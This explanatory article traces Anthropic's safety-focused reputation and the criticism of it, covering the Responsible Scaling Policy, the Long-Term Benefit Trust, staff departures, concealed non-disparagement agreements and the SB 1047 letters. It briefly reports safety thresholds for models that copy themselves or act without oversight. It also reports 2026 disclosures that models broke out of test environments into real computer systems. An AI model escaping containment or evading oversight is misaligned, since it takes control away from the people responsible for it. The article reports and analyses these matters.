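# Anthropic's reputation as the safety-minded AI lab, and the criticism of it, 2024–2025

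## What Anthropic said it was for

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude language models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 under Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president. Like OpenAI and Google, it builds frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Its stated reason for building them set it apart from the start. Its founders thought that advanced AI might prove catastrophic, and they argued that a company that puts safety first lowers the total risk by building frontier models itself. This argument brought Anthropic staff, money and goodwill from people who worried about AI. During 2024 and 2025, some of those people said that Anthropic's lobbying, changes to its own safety rules and search for investors in the Gulf were inconsistent with the argument.

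When Anthropic filed to go public in 2026, it repeated the warning it began with, telling investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

### Leaving OpenAI

Dario Amodei spent roughly five years at OpenAI, the last few as a research leader on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020, and his sister and nearly a dozen colleagues went too. By almost every account, safety was part of the reason, but people dispute how much other reasons mattered.

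In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei denied that the group left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or a dislike of commercialisation, noting that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was over how to bring powerful AI into the world cautiously and honestly, with safety as more than a recruiting line. The Information had reported in November 2023 that he and others left because they thought OpenAI was commercialising too quickly. That is closer to his account than his denial suggests, since a person can accept selling a model and still object to the pace. In another interview, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, he said more bluntly that he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, and that they kept the key decisions on governance, safety studies and releases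 for themselves. Daniela Amodei put it more gently in a talk published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), saying that the founders were running towards something rather than away from it.

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal* interviewed current and former employees of both companies for a 2026 account, republished by To Vima, and found a good deal of office politics as well as principle. In 2017 Amodei considered quitting over an idea of Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, to sell artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) to the nuclear powers, including Russia and China. In 2018 he agreed to stay if Sam Altman, who was taking charge, kept Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, from running the lab. He then learned that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him. Later disputes were over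 credit and whether Brockman could work on the language models. Amodei was also angry to discover that two of his colleagues were going to meet Barack Obama without him.

He also kept more than 200 pages of notes, which *The New Yorker* used in an April 2026 investigation of Altman. According to Tech Brew, the notes record his push for a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, under which the lab would stop competing with a safety-minded rival close to building artificial general intelligence and help it instead. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of his and Sutskever's memos as a pile of alleged deceptions. Notes from the time are better evidence of motive than interviews the head of a competitor gives years later, though they still give only one side's account. Together with the *Journal*'s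 reporting, they suggest a real disagreement about safety among people who were also fighting for control.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that, according to To Vima, divided AI companies into market companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, and public-good companies, which do safety research and address AI's dangers and opportunities. He wrote that the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. Commerce was therefore part of the plan before Anthropic existed, and critics who accuse the company of betraying a non-commercial ideal have the history wrong. They could more fairly question whether it kept to anything like those proportions.

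### The founding premise

*Core views on AI safety*, an essay Anthropic published in March 2023, gives the fullest statement of the premise. It starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as more computation goes into training them. The computation behind the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and the company put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. Yet nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. People might be unable to spot bad decisions by a system more competent than they are, just as a chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The company conceded that this whole picture might be wrong and that its line of work might bias its views.

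Anthropic argued that safety research needs frontier models, because the worst problems might arise only in systems near human level. It said that some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model learns by judging answers against a written set of principles. Researchers also need to see how well a method works as models grow, and if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to prove it. Anthropic said that renting access to another company's system would not be enough, because much of the research involves examining a model's internals and retraining it.

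Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a text on how the company governs itself, adds reasons for selling frontier models to that case for building them. The models are expensive, and sales help pay for them. A viable business also has influence, through what Anthropic calls a race to the top, in which competitors copy one another's safety practices. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei described this as a better alternative to arguing with a boss. People leave with others they trust and run a "clean experiment", and if customers and recruits like the result, other companies will imitate it. On this view, it does not matter which company wins.

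The plan had an obvious danger, which Anthropic named itself. It said that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. Too much caution, on the other hand, would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. The company called this a balancing act and offered no formula for it, but it did describe some of its practice. It generally did not publish research on making models more capable. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, and began to deploy it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. (Some early investors say that they heard a firmer assurance than this.)

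Anthropic said it did not know how hard AI safety would turn out to be, and it described a range of scenarios. In an optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In an intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific work can prevent it. In a pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build or deploy one, and Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and sound the alarm. In a scenario close to the pessimistic one, its job might include halting AI progress while safety research caught up. Anthropic wrote that, because signs of a pessimistic scenario could appear suddenly, it should always act as if it might be in one unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

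This rule is weaker than assuming the worst, since it only requires the company to treat the worst as possible. It also includes no test for "sufficient evidence". Such a test would be hard to write because, according to the essay, a pessimistic world might look just like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

Andy Matuschak, an early reader, found the whole case unpersuasive for a different reason. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, he pointed out that it didn't discuss incentives. He argued that founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist it needed a long justification. He also noted that the essay didn't explain how Anthropic would affect other labs. Both criticisms of the essay are fair. The company's answer about other labs was the race to the top, and in September 2023 it also offered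 something on incentives by publishing a set of written rules and more detail about a body that could choose directors.

### The rules and the trust

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out the safeguards that Anthropic's models need as they grow more capable. According to *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?*, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. Version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023) dealt only with catastrophes that a model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models, or to delay their release, whenever the safeguards were not ready. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this pause commitment perhaps the most notable part. The company also undertook to manage its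 finances so that it could afford a pause. It reserved the right to loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were scaling recklessly towards disaster. Any change needed the board's approval. The weak point was that Anthropic would be evaluating its own models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged this in VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*, speaking of a "temptation to make the tests too easy", which board approval was meant to guard against.

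The RSP's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are numbered sets of safeguards that get stricter as the number rises, modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for models that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 at ASL-2, for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are too unreliable to matter much in practice. ASL-3 would apply once a model crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. A model would cross it by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or by showing early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without people. Anthropic would then have to protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminals and terrorists were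 unlikely to steal them. Before release, expert testers would also have to try and fail to get catastrophic help from the model. The company left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model. To avoid overshooting a threshold, it would test after every fourfold increase in effective computation, using tests meant to trigger with a sixfold margin to spare. The policy also ruled out measuring Claude's risk against what other companies' language models already made possible.

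Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against the interests of stockholders. Willison (2026), quoting certificates of incorporation that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the state, gives the purpose in the versions after 2021 as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", which does not mention slowing AI down. The legal form allows directors to put the public first but does not make them answer to the public if they don't. The move to the stock market will test it further, because the pressure for profit will grow, as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) noted.

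The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) was Anthropic's attempt to fill that gap in accountability. It consists of five people with no financial stake in the company, who hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. The share of directors they elect was to grow in stages to a majority within four years. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had advised Anthropic on the design as outside counsel, presented it as a novel form of corporate governance in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, who would then elect their successors. Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary business and act only on rare, high-stakes matters, such as whether its leaders had reason to test a model for catastrophic risk before rushing it to market. The company called the trust an experiment and, as a failsafe, allowed a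 large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It did not say how large. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the website AI Lab Watch, concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

### Why people worried about AI trusted it

By early 2024, many people who took AI risk seriously treated Anthropic as the lab to trust. Some of this trust came from personal ties. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had founded a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism, one of the first movements to take the dangers of AI seriously, and had sat on OpenAI's board. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher whose organisation had also advised on the RSP, was one of the first trustees. The people Anthropic hoped to hire knew of both men, and prominent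 members of that community advised engineers to apply.

Events at OpenAI added to Anthropic's reputation for safety. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose job was to put the mission above profit, fired Altman. The Information reported that the directors approached Amodei about taking over and merging the two companies. Neither happened, and within days Altman was back and most of those directors were leaving. OpenAI no longer looked like a frontier company whose safety promises might survive commercial pressure, and Anthropic had just published both a safety policy and a plan for its board.

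Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 was the strongest evidence in its favour, because the company plausibly gave something up by waiting. The rest was still mostly intention. Anthropic rated its models at ASL-2, so it had not yet had to give anything up under its pause commitment, and the trustees did not yet choose most of the board.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about Anthropic since then have often run together three questions that need different evidence.

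Finding out whether Anthropic is better on safety than its rivals requires judging several companies by the same standard. A company could come out ahead in that comparison and still be careless, if its rivals are more careless.

Whether Anthropic keeps its word depends on what it promised, so the evidence is in dated texts and in what the company did afterwards. Rivals' conduct is irrelevant. If a critic says that Anthropic dropped a commitment and a defender replies that OpenAI never made one, both can be right, because the two claims don't conflict.

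Anthropic's founding premise is that its existence lowers the risk from AI. This is by far the hardest claim to check, because it requires a comparison with a world in which the founders had stayed where they were or done something else with their talent and their investors' money. Anthropic's record on its promises can't settle the question, since a company could keep every promise and still make matters worse by pushing its competitors to hurry, or break one and still do more good than harm if its research and example changed how the others behaved.

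## Where OpenAI's departing safety staff went, and what leavers could say

During 2024 OpenAI lost much of the staff it had hired to make powerful AI safe, and two of the most senior went to Anthropic. Such moves are evidence about whether Anthropic is better than its rivals, because researchers know these companies better than outsiders do and stake their careers on the choice. But someone who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic has seen only OpenAI from the inside, and knows Anthropic mostly through its reputation and friends. Former Anthropic employees know it better, but until July 2024 some of them had contracts that barred them from criticizing it.

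### Leike and Schulman

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the company's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. Both announced in mid-May 2024 that they were leaving, and Leike posted only "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). On 17 May he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team.

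In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power. According to Quartz, citing Fortune, the team never came close to getting it, and OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for AI chips. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but their allegation is more specific than a complaint about culture.

Leike announced on 28 May that he had joined Anthropic. Mobile World Live noted that OpenAI unveiled a new safety and security committee under Sam Altman the same day. Leike said his team at Anthropic would "continue the superalignment mission" by working on scalable oversight (finding ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check), weak-to-strong generalisation (testing whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model to behave well) and automated alignment research (having AI systems do part of the safety research). Data Phoenix reported that he would answer to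 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and that the company's existing scalable oversight researchers would move under Leike.

Leike continued his research programme at Anthropic, which fits his account that OpenAI's priorities had driven him out. His move is weaker evidence about Anthropic. He wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for this research, and people could have cited that choice in OpenAI's favour, just as they later cited his move to Anthropic in Anthropic's.

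John Schulman's departure is harder to interpret. He co-founded OpenAI, played a key role in building ChatGPT, and by 2024 was head of alignment science and a member of the new safety committee, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024). In early August 2024 he said he was going to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. But he also said he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI", whose leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*).

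Schulman's statement contradicts that of Leike, who had left OpenAI less than three months earlier. Schulman may have been polite about a company he had helped to found. The two men may also have seen different things, since Schulman ran part of the work that turned models into products, where resources may have been easier to get. If he meant what he wrote, his move is evidence in favour of Anthropic as a place to do alignment research, but not evidence against OpenAI. It is weak evidence either way, because he left Anthropic after about five months, for reasons Goldman could not establish. By February 2025 he was joining a start-up run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

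### The others who left

Leike and Schulman were among many safety staff who left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there until April 2024, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. He said that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. He could not speak for everyone who left, but he suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was close to building such a system and not ready for it.

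This is one critic's estimate, and some of the Superalignment researchers who stayed at OpenAI had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Besides Schulman, Goldman names seven recent leavers (Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov) but not their next employers, so the list is not evidence that they preferred Anthropic.

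Anthropic benefited from OpenAI's troubles. At the end of May 2024, Fortune (2024) suggested that former director Helen Toner's revelations about Altman had fed a growing distrust of him, which might be helping Anthropic recruit. Staff were still moving from OpenAI to Anthropic in January 2026, when Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users in mental distress, joined Anthropic's alignment team (Field, 2026, *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*). Vallone had spent three years at OpenAI and would work under Leike, according to the copy of the story on Techyes.

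Other departing safety staff did not join Anthropic. Sutskever started his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his former colleague William Saunders became public critics of OpenAI. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence, left in October 2024 to do policy research and advocacy in the non-profit sector. He wanted more independence and found OpenAI's limits on what he could publish too tight. He also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for artificial general intelligence, a judgement that includes Anthropic.

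### SignalFire's figures

Figures from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose software tracks the careers of more than 650 million people, seem to show which way most people were moving, which a handful of careers cannot. The firm reported that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio between DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier, 80% were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

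These numbers cover engineers and employees in general, most of whom do not work on safety. SignalFire attributed Anthropic's success to autonomy, flexible working, clear career paths and Claude's popularity among developers, not to safety. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, added the company's commitment to safety as an attraction, with Leike as the example.

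The data come from public LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves, and SignalFire warned of errors and missing dates. SignalFire also did not publish the number of people who moved. A ratio of 8 to 1 could mean 80 people against 10, or 16 against 2, and in the smaller case a couple of people changing their minds would change the ratio a lot.

Company size may matter more than any of this. Take an invented example with two firms, one with 2,000 engineers and the other with 500. In a given year, 2% of the engineers at each firm leave for the other. That sends 40 people from the large firm to the small one and 10 people back, a ratio of 4 to 1, although no engineer at either firm is any keener to move than the rest. In general,

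ratio of movers = (ratio of headcounts) × (ratio of leaving rates).

Dividing the ratio of movers by the ratio of headcounts gives a measure of engineers' preference. In the example, 4 divided by 4 is 1, which means no preference. If the large firm had sent 80 people and received 10, the result would be 2, and its engineers would be twice as likely to move as the other firm's.

SignalFire's note on method does not mention adjusting for company size. The phrase "8 times more likely" suggests a comparison of rates, but the firm also acknowledged that some of the DeepMind gap was to be expected, partly because DeepMind's team is larger. It would have had little reason to say this if it had already adjusted for size, so the published ratios are probably plain counts of movers. OpenAI was larger than Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, the period covered. If it had two to four times as many engineers,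 adjusting for size would reduce the 8 to 1 ratio to between 4 to 1 and 2 to 1, which would still favor Anthropic. The count also favors a fast-growing company, because it has more jobs to offer.

The retention figures do not have this problem, since each is a share of a company's own hires. Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is too small to mean anything. Its 13-point lead over OpenAI is harder to dismiss, though people at a start-up whose value is rising have a financial reason to stay.

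Researchers had financial reasons both to stay at their labs and to join Anthropic. Nolan reported that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year, and that DeepMind reportedly held some of its people to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months on full pay. But Anthropic offered shares, which became more attractive as a stock market listing came closer. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that by August 2026 some researchers wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public. One of its sources said that Dario Amodei had voiced concern about recruits coming for the money rather than the mission. Researchers also told Axios that they cared about computing power and influence over what a company builds. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 was more plausibly making a statement about safety than someone who joined in 2026.

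### The concealed agreements

What departing staff say can tell outsiders more than how many left, if they are free to talk. In May 2024 it emerged that people leaving OpenAI often were not. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), the company's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. OpenAI had used such terms since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, and the equity at stake was often worth millions of dollars. OpenAI backed down after Kokotajlo refused to sign and told Piper about the terms.

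Around the start of July, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had done something similar. He said he knew from private information that it had offered at least one employee a significant sum to sign a concealed non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise never to say anything bad about the company and never to tell anyone about the promise. He added that he knew of no case in which Anthropic had threatened vested equity.

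Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, answered for the company. *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* contains his posts and a note that another co-founder, Jack Clark, confirmed the answer as Anthropic's official position. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied these agreements to vested equity, but had put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. Anyone who had signed was free to say so, he wrote, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people raising safety concerns. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signatories could mention them.

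Habryka called that last point a straightforward lie, because the agreements he knew of plainly forbade any mention. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had spent six months at Anthropic and left in mid-2022, then confirmed that he had signed one. He later published the wording in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. Each side agreed not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, with exceptions for whistleblowing that British law protects and for reports to the police or regulators. Both also had to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential. That wording is clear, so on this agreement at least Habryka was right and McCandlish wrong. That doesn't show that McCandlish lied, and Nanda thought he might not have known about the agreement. When Habryka pressed him, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement, but he did not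 say that it had.

The rest of Nanda's account is more favorable to Anthropic. The company paid him cash for signing and did not threaten to take away anything he had already earned. It also paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated other changes. Nanda did not contest the secrecy clause, and in hindsight thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak. When he asked to be released from both clauses, Anthropic agreed. He then said he was broadly a fan of the company and had recommended safety jobs there to friends. He mainly criticized its willingness to push the frontier of AI and worsen the race between labs.

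Other people on the forum pointed out that companies usually offer severance agreements only to staff they dismiss, and that both clauses are standard. One had found them in templates from a leading investor and a leading law firm. Someone who declined to sign would typically lose a few weeks' or months' extra pay, whereas an OpenAI employee might have lost a fortune. A researcher who left Anthropic in June 2023 said the company had never offered him such an agreement. Anthropic's practice was therefore much milder than OpenAI's. The timing of its disclosure looks worse for the company, because it began removing the clauses within weeks of the OpenAI scandal but said nothing in public until Habryka forced it to.

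Most of the harm came from the secrecy of the non-disparagement agreements, because it kept outsiders from judging what a leaver's silence meant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all leavers with a serious safety complaint would voice it if they were free to, and that an outsider starts with even odds that a given leaver has such a complaint. If the leaver is free to speak and says nothing, the outsider should lower the odds to 1 to 2. If the leaver has signed an agreement and keeps to it, silence is equally likely with or without a complaint, so the odds stay even. When the agreements are secret, the outsider cannot tell which leavers have signed. If a quarter have, silence lowers the odds only to 5 to 8, and if nearly all have, it hardly lowers them at all. Outsiders did not know the true share, so the lack of public complaints from former Anthropic staff before July 2024 was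 very weak evidence of good conduct.

Their silence became more informative after that, though not fully. McCandlish's general release freed signers to raise safety concerns and to say that they had signed. It did not clearly cover other criticism, and Nanda had to ask for a wider release of his own. McCandlish also said that Anthropic would keep honouring mutual agreements, and some forum users inferred that its founders might still be bound by one with OpenAI. If such an agreement exists, its terms are not public. It might help explain the founders' milder accounts of why they left, though Amodei has also given a blunter one.

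Current and former Anthropic employees could also report breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously through an outside platform. At the time, these reports went to McCandlish and, if escalated, to Daniela Amodei. Forum users objected that someone with a complaint about her brother would want a different director, and an Anthropic employee agreed to suggest one.

### Coxon's resignation

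In the two years after the dispute, it was still rare for people leaving Anthropic to criticize it publicly. Mrinank Sharma, its head of safeguards research, resigned on 9 February 2026, warning that the world was in danger from AI and much else. According to NE Herald's *‘World in peril’* (2026), many commentators suspected he left over compromises on safety, but Sharma did not make his reasons clear in his note, which drew on the poets Rilke and Stafford.

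Jacob Coxon was much blunter when he announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, rather than on safety. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon said OpenAI staff had not taken in how much was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. By 13 September his thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation from OpenAI, according to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

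The announcement came at an awkward time for both companies. That summer, each had disclosed that its models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Both had paused some evaluations while they added safeguards.

Speaking out had a financial cost for Coxon. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would vest, so he had nothing to gain from the company's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI and might have benefited if Anthropic looked bad, though he had attacked OpenAI just as publicly. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that it might in the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

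Coxon's testimony therefore slightly favours Anthropic on whether it keeps its promises. He objected instead to its founding premise, because he thought that a company full of people who understood the danger was racing anyway. He urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions, which fed a wider argument over whether safety-minded people should work at such companies.

Two senior colleagues publicly supported Coxon while still working at Anthropic, which Nanda had given up the right to do even after leaving. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there that works on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that more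 senior employees worried more. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Dario Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to continue developing AI.

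## Anthropic's two letters on California's SB 1047

In the summer of 2024, California came close to making safety plans like Anthropic's compulsory through a bill called SB 1047. Anthropic wrote to the state's politicians about the bill in July and again in August. These letters are firmer evidence than the career moves and silences of staff, because Anthropic proposed specific changes that anyone can compare with the bill. People who cite the letters, including some of the company's admirers, often get them wrong.

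### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed three sponsors, among them the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and several opposing trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet.

Anthropic first responded to the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). That version applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations also counted as making one, whatever the cost. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical,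 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person, and other harms of similar gravity.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a Safety and Security Protocol (SSP). Following the SSP had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined "reasonable assurance" only as not meaning full or practical certainty. The SSP also had to name specific tests, state which results would be good enough, and give enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.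 It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor every year. A senior officer had to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury.

A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would receive the SSPs and certificates and issue guidance that developers had to "consider". The state's attorney general could sue over any breach. From 2026 the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat, even if nobody had been harmed. Courts could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if it had already caused harm, property had been stolen, or there was an imminent threat to public safety.

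The Assembly committee called these requirements "not onerous", partly because they resembled what developers already claimed to do. It also denied that the bill created a licensing system or a kill switch for other people's copies of a model, since the shutdown duty covered only models a developer controlled. Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024) pointed out that the bill did not mention private use, so it was unclear how the ban on risky releases applied to companies that used their models in-house.

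### Support if amended

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, under the heading "SUPPORT IF AMENDED". Hank Dempsey, who led the company's state and local policy work, signed the letter. Axios (2024) published the letter two days later, reporting that Anthropic did not support the bill but might do so later. Dempsey promised support if the legislature made all the changes he listed. If it made only some, Anthropic "may or may not" support the result.

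Dempsey began by agreeing with the bill's supporters that AI systems would probably soon be capable of catastrophic harm, that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk, and that regulation should supply them. He compared SSPs to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and similar documents from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic had by then applied its policy to two major product launches and found it a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model. He wanted to keep the bill's "safety core," the idea that frontier companies should have such a plan, be honest about it, and have a reason to make it work.

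Dempsey's main objection was to pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to act against a company for unsafe practice before any damage occurs. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting their policy, and the first time they applied it to a product they found many ambiguities. He argued that if Anthropic was still working out what the first such policy meant, a new agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily choose the wrong standards. Companies would then spend their effort complying with bad rules, and the industry might get stuck with them.

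Dempsey proposed deterrence instead of prescribed standards. Every company training a model for more than $100 million would have to publish an SSP, but could decide what went into it. If a weakness in the SSP materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. He accepted that this was unusual. Courts would not blame a laptop maker for an attack a terrorist planned on a laptop, because the maker could not have prevented it. But an AI developer can train a model to refuse, he argued, and so has a duty to investigate how people might misuse it and to take reasonable precautions.

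This is a real argument about a young field, and it would have made AI developers answerable for things that makers of most other tools are not. But liability has a well-known weakness when the damage could exceed everything a company owns. Take a precaution that costs $30 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. It is worth 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million to society. A company that can pay out at most $10 billion before it goes bankrupt saves only 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million by taking it. A company that looked only at its own losses would skip the precaution. In general,

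benefit of a precaution to the company = (reduction in the chance of catastrophe) × (the damage or the company's assets, whichever is smaller).

Fines imposed before any harm occurs strengthen the incentive to take the precaution, but in this example a first fine is not enough. The bill's maximum fine for a first violation on a $100 million model is $10 million, which would bring the company's total cost of skipping the precaution to $20 million, still less than the $30 million it saves. The $30 million fine for a repeat violation would bring the total to $40 million and make the precaution worth taking. Dempsey considered it an advantage of deterrence that honest sceptics could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril", but other people would also be in danger if the sceptics were wrong.

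His list had six main requests and nine that he called minor. The main ones were to narrow pre-harm enforcement, consider the quality of a company's SSP when judging its care after a catastrophe, abolish the Frontier Model Division, drop a rule on uniform pricing for AI models and computing power, drop the checks cloud providers would have to run on large customers, and narrow whistleblower protections. Some of the minor ones mattered a good deal, such as removing the penalty of perjury and giving companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident.

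### What changed in August

The Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill in mid-August. Wiener had already told The Nation (2024) that his team was positive about the "bulk" of Anthropic's proposals, though he was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurs. After the vote, he said he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate agreed the next day. The table compares the July text and Anthropic's requests with the final text (California Legislature, 2024).

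| | Text of 3 July | Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | A new division under a five-member board issues guidance and standards and reviews certificates | Abolish it; let the existing Government Operations Agency raise the threshold for covered models | No division; the agency updates the thresholds and issues guidance and binding audit rules, which a nine-member board must approve |
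| State suits | Fines for any breach, with or without harm; court orders against a model only after harm or theft, or for an imminent threat | Before harm, allow suits only over failure to write, publish or implement an SSP, materially false statements about it, or imminent catastrophic risk | Fines on developers for safety breaches only after harm or theft, or for an imminent threat; court orders for any breach |
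| Customer checks by cloud providers | Providers must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model, and assess whether they mean to train one | Delete | Kept |
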